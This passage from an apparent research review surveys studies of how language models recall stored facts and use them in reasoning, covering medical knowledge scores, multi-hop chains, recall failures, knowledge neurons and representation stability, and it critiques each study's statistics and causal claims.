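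Knowing whether the recalled facts are correct therefore helps only slightly in predicting which of several attempts at a question is right. The gains come from a simulation, and a system that can search the web to check the facts could often look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding correct facts during training.

The comparison within questions also doesn't prove that false facts cause the wrong answers. A model might settle on a wrong answer early and then state false facts that fit it. Researchers could test this by replacing one correct fact in a trace with a false one and having the model answer again. Reasoning doesn't always help either. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes cases where a model answers correctly without reasoning but incorrectly after reasoning.

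### Correct facts in medical reasoning

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (June 2025) introduced the Knowledge Index, a score for the facts in a model's reasoning. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into steps and turns the medical knowledge in each step into a search query. It then checks whether the step agrees with the text retrieved from medical textbooks. The index is the share of steps that agree, so a solution with five of its six steps consistent with the textbooks scores 83%.

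This measures only whether the facts a model states are correct, so a model that states one correct fact and omits the other three it needs can get a perfect score.

The researchers also measured information gain, which is how much each step reduces another model's uncertainty about the correct answer. On four of five medical tests, accuracy correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index than with information gain. On PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, the correlation was 0.897 for the Knowledge Index and 0.465 for information gain. When both were averaged over the five tests, accuracy and the Knowledge Index had a correlation of 0.998.

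These correlations appear to compare a few versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rather than individual questions. The published averages show that this comparison is fragile. The "distilled" versions learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before their medical training.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Knowledge Index (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical examples | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen, medical examples and reinforcement learning | 60.0 | 64.2 |
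| Distilled, medical examples | 38.1 | 56.5 |
| Distilled, medical examples and reinforcement learning | 31.5 | 54.3 |
| Qwen, no medical training | 48.2 | 49.7 |

Across the first four versions, the correlation between Knowledge Index and accuracy is 0.99. Adding the last version lowers it to about 0.6, because that model has the lowest Knowledge Index but is more accurate than both distilled versions. The paper gives two different accuracies for the untrained model, but the correlation across all five versions is between 0.6 and 0.7 with either figure.

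Reinforcement learning without the medical examples raised Qwen's Knowledge Index by 10.5 points but its accuracy by only 1.6. The researchers believe that this training teaches a model to avoid lines of reasoning with false facts rather than giving it new ones. The result is again an association, because the training may have changed many other things about the model.

In one of the paper's examples, a distilled model got every medical fact in its reasoning right but still gave the wrong answer. It recommended the eye drug fluorometholone without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects. The Knowledge Index doesn't capture this error because the model omitted an option rather than stating something false.

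The researchers calculated the Knowledge Index only for medicine, where they had textbooks to check it against, so there is no equivalent result for mathematics. For mathematics, they reported accuracy and information gain, and reinforcement learning improved both.

### Chains of facts from documents

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, released in August 2025, makes the strongest claim of a link between facts and answers. It reports that correct answers came "almost exclusively" from chains of reasoning in which every step was correct. But the facts came from documents in the prompt, so the study tests how models use supplied facts, not whether they can recall them.

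The researchers gave six models 240 questions from three collections. Each question required facts from several documents. One question was whether Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins lived longer, and the documents gave both men's birth and death years. After removing questions whose documents did not contain the answer, the researchers had 1,080 responses. Human annotators compared the steps in each response with the required ones. A chain of steps counted as fully correct only if it had exactly the required number of steps and no mistakes.

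Reasoning chains with missing steps rarely led to a correct answer. Irrelevant steps were also associated with wrong answers, especially when they came early in the chain. Smaller models had more trouble with long chains. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning produced fully correct chains for 53% of two-step questions, 16% of three-step questions and 9% of four-step questions.

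"Almost exclusively" does not fit all of the study's results. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three collections, DeepSeek-R1 had very high accuracy but far fewer fully correct chains. For example, if a model answered 80% of the questions correctly but had a fully correct chain on only 50%, at least three-eighths of its correct answers would have come from chains that were not fully correct. On HotpotQA, accuracy also stayed high even though the models often took unnecessary steps.

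Some of those chains contained all the required facts. A chain that includes every required step plus an irrelevant one has full coverage but does not count as fully correct. The result about missing steps is therefore more relevant to coverage. That result is an association, since the researchers did not remove steps to see whether the answers changed. The annotators also judged the answers while counting the steps, so a correct answer may have made them more generous about the reasoning.

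### Stored facts that some questions don't reach

Even when a question asks for a single fact, whether a model answers correctly depends heavily on how the question is posed. Calderon and colleagues examined this in their February 2026 study, in which the strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts but often failed to recall them.

Each of the 2,150 facts had ten questions: two for encoding, four for knowledge and four multiple-choice versions that tested whether the model could recognize the answer. Thirteen models answered each question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million responses. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right, and it counted as knowing a fact if it passed all four knowledge questions.

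Each fact then falls into one of five profiles for a given model:

- **Direct recall:** the model has encoded the fact and knows it without reasoning.
- **Recall with thinking:** it has encoded the fact but knows it only with reasoning.
- **Recall failure:** it has encoded the fact but does not know it even with reasoning.
- **Inference without encoding:** it has not encoded the fact but gets it right with reasoning, perhaps by deducing it or making an educated guess.
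- **Encoding failure:** it has neither encoded the fact nor answers correctly.

The table gives the share of facts in each of the first three profiles, and its last column combines the other two. Encoding failures make up nearly all of that column for Gemma 3 27B and about four-fifths of it for GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Direct recall (%) | Recall with thinking (%) | Recall failure (%) | Not encoded (%) |
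|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 2.0 |

GPT-5 did not know 15.9% of the facts even with reasoning. About three-quarters of these were recall failures, compared with nearly nine-tenths for Gemini 3 Pro. Adding more facts to the training text would therefore fix few of these models' errors on this test. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training, so models may lack more facts from less accessible sources.

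The direction of the question made a large difference. The answer to a direct question is whatever the original article mentions second, such as the club where Oasis first played. The answer to a reverse question is what the article mentions first, in this case the band. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83.0% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74.0% on reverse ones. When given answer options, it did better on reverse questions (90.7%) than on direct ones (86.0%). The model could evidently recognize many connections that it failed to produce on its own.

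These figures imply that whether a fact counts as known often depends on the question. GPT-5 passed all four knowledge questions for about 65% of its encoded facts, so it failed at least one for the other 35%. It recalled 83% on direct questions, so it failed all four for at most 17%. That leaves at least 18% for which it passed some questions and failed others.

Changing only a question's wording mattered less. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely follow Wikipedia's wording with more conversational versions and found no significant difference in performance in 104 statistical tests. A fact can still count as known in one wording and not in another, but these differences roughly cancelled out over the whole set of questions.

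This affects how to interpret coverage, because a model may recall a fact in only one direction. A researcher may ask where Oasis first played, mark the fact as known, and then ask a longer question that names the club and requires the model to recall the band. A wrong answer would look like a composition failure even if the model could not recall the fact in that direction.

GPT-5 had a similar problem recalling rare facts. It encoded 90.7% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the articles and 98.4% of those from the most-visited fifth. But without reasoning, it recalled only 52.9% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 77.8% of the popular ones.

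Reasoning narrowed the gaps between direct and reverse questions and between popular and rare facts. It raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse questions, leaving a difference of 2 points. It also added 26 points for rare facts and 16 for popular ones. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that the models couldn't recall without it, but only about 5 to 15% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues noted in August 2026 that it is still unclear how to determine when a model needs to reason.

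Switching reasoning on and off for the same questions shows that reasoning causes some of the improvement. The link between encoding and recovery is only an association, though encoding is still a useful predictor of whether reasoning will help. A model may have encoded a fact because it knows more about the whole topic, and that wider knowledge could help it deduce or guess the answer.

### Strengthening and suppressing recall

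Some earlier research tried to control recall inside the network. It built on a 2022 proposal that a transformer stores each fact in particular knowledge neurons, units that become more active when the model expresses that fact. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) used this idea to test whether models recall the required facts when they answer two-step questions.

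The researchers wrote 4,550 questions that each require two facts, and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For example, answering who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice requires the facts that General Motors makes the car and that Mary Barra chairs General Motors. The researchers kept only the questions for which a model could give both facts separately. They then found the neurons that contributed most to each of those separate answers.

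When the models answered the two-step questions without written reasoning, these neurons were 8 to 13% less active than when the models answered about each fact alone. The researchers then amplified the neurons for both facts on questions that a model got wrong, and set their activity to zero on questions it got right. As a control, they did the same with equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons.

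| Model | Wrong answers fixed (%) | Fixed with random neurons (%) | Right answers lost (%) | Lost with random neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31.1 | 2.7 | 77.3 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.0 | 17.8 | 63.9 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1 | 0.9 | 91.6 | 3.7 |

The experiment shows that these neurons affect the answers. The researchers conclude that failed recall causes more than a third of the errors. That estimate is slightly high for Mistral and doesn't account for the errors that random neurons also fixed. The paper's overall accuracy figures also don't match the table. For Mistral, fixing 31.1% of the wrong answers should raise accuracy by 11.2 points, but the reported increase is 15.1 points.

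A more serious problem is that the second fact has the same answer as the whole question. The neurons for "Mary Barra chairs General Motors" help the model produce "Mary Barra", so amplifying them could push the model toward the right name without making it connect the two facts. Amplifying only the second fact's neurons fixed 29 to 35% of the errors, nearly as many as amplifying both sets.

The first fact is a cleaner test because its answer, General Motors, is only an intermediate step. Amplifying the neurons for this fact fixed 18 to 21% of the errors, though for Llama 2 the random control fixed nearly as many. Setting them to zero made 32 to 38% of the correct answers wrong. This is reasonable evidence that small models get some answers right because they recall the intermediate fact.

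The researchers also classified a correct answer as a shortcut if the neurons for at least one fact were not active enough to suggest recall. Without written reasoning, shortcuts made up 28 to 44% of the correct answers. When the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning, the share fell to between 2 and 11%. All of these results assume that a fact uses the same neurons in a simple question and in a two-step one. If it uses different neurons, some of the supposed shortcuts may be ordinary recall.

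### Stable and unstable facts

A newer approach examines the model's whole internal state instead of looking for neurons that belong to one fact. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (October 2026), Shi, Li and colleagues tested whether a model represents a fact in a similar way when a question about it changes. They used 2,592 facts and 1,819 math problems. Each had an original question and versions with different wording, a different format, added context or another language.

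They recorded the model's activations just before it started its answer, in the last quarter of its layers. A change of language shifts the activations for all facts in a similar way, so they first removed the shift that the facts had in common. They then measured how far each fact had still moved from its position in the original question. The stability score is

stability = 1 / (1 + D)

where D is this distance divided by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind. A fact that doesn't move scores 1, and one that moves as far as the typical distance to another fact scores 0.5. The average for facts in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.41.

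To test whether stability predicts correct answers, Shi and colleagues took the items for which a model answered the original question correctly. They set aside one type of changed question, calculated stability from the others, and measured accuracy on the type they had set aside. Qwen2.5-7B answered 83.8% of the set-aside questions correctly for items with high stability and 66.3% for items with low stability. In one error, a model correctly placed the municipality of Acolman in Mexico when asked the original question, but placed it in Pakistan when asked a changed version.

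This is a genuine prediction, because the researchers computed the stability score without the questions they used to measure accuracy. But the model's output already contained most of the predictive information. Features of the output alone predicted Qwen2.5-7B's failures with an AUROC of 0.715. Adding each item's stability raised this only to 0.717. Adding a second measure, of how well a whole group of related facts keeps its internal arrangement, raised it to 0.733.

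The relation was also inconsistent across models. From the 14-billion- to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1% while stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480. Across all 16 models, the published averages for accuracy and stability have a rank correlation of −0.02. Within each of the four families the correlation is between 0.4 and 1, so, as with KnowledgeBerg's averages, combining families hides the relation.

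Shi and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal state causes the correct answer. They inserted the state from the original question while the model was processing a changed version of that question. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when they inserted the state from a different fact of the same kind. Around the middle of the network, the two rates were 38% and 36%.

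The experiment shows that the late states carry information that produces the particular answer, but not that stability itself makes answers correct. By the last layers, a model has largely determined its next word, so inserting a late state may just transfer an answer the model has already found. To test stability, researchers would have to make a fact's representation more stable without inserting the answer.

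A model can have stable representations and still answer incorrectly. The smallest Gemma model in the study had a stability of 0.684 on the math problems, higher than any Qwen model, but solved only 2.2% of the problems.
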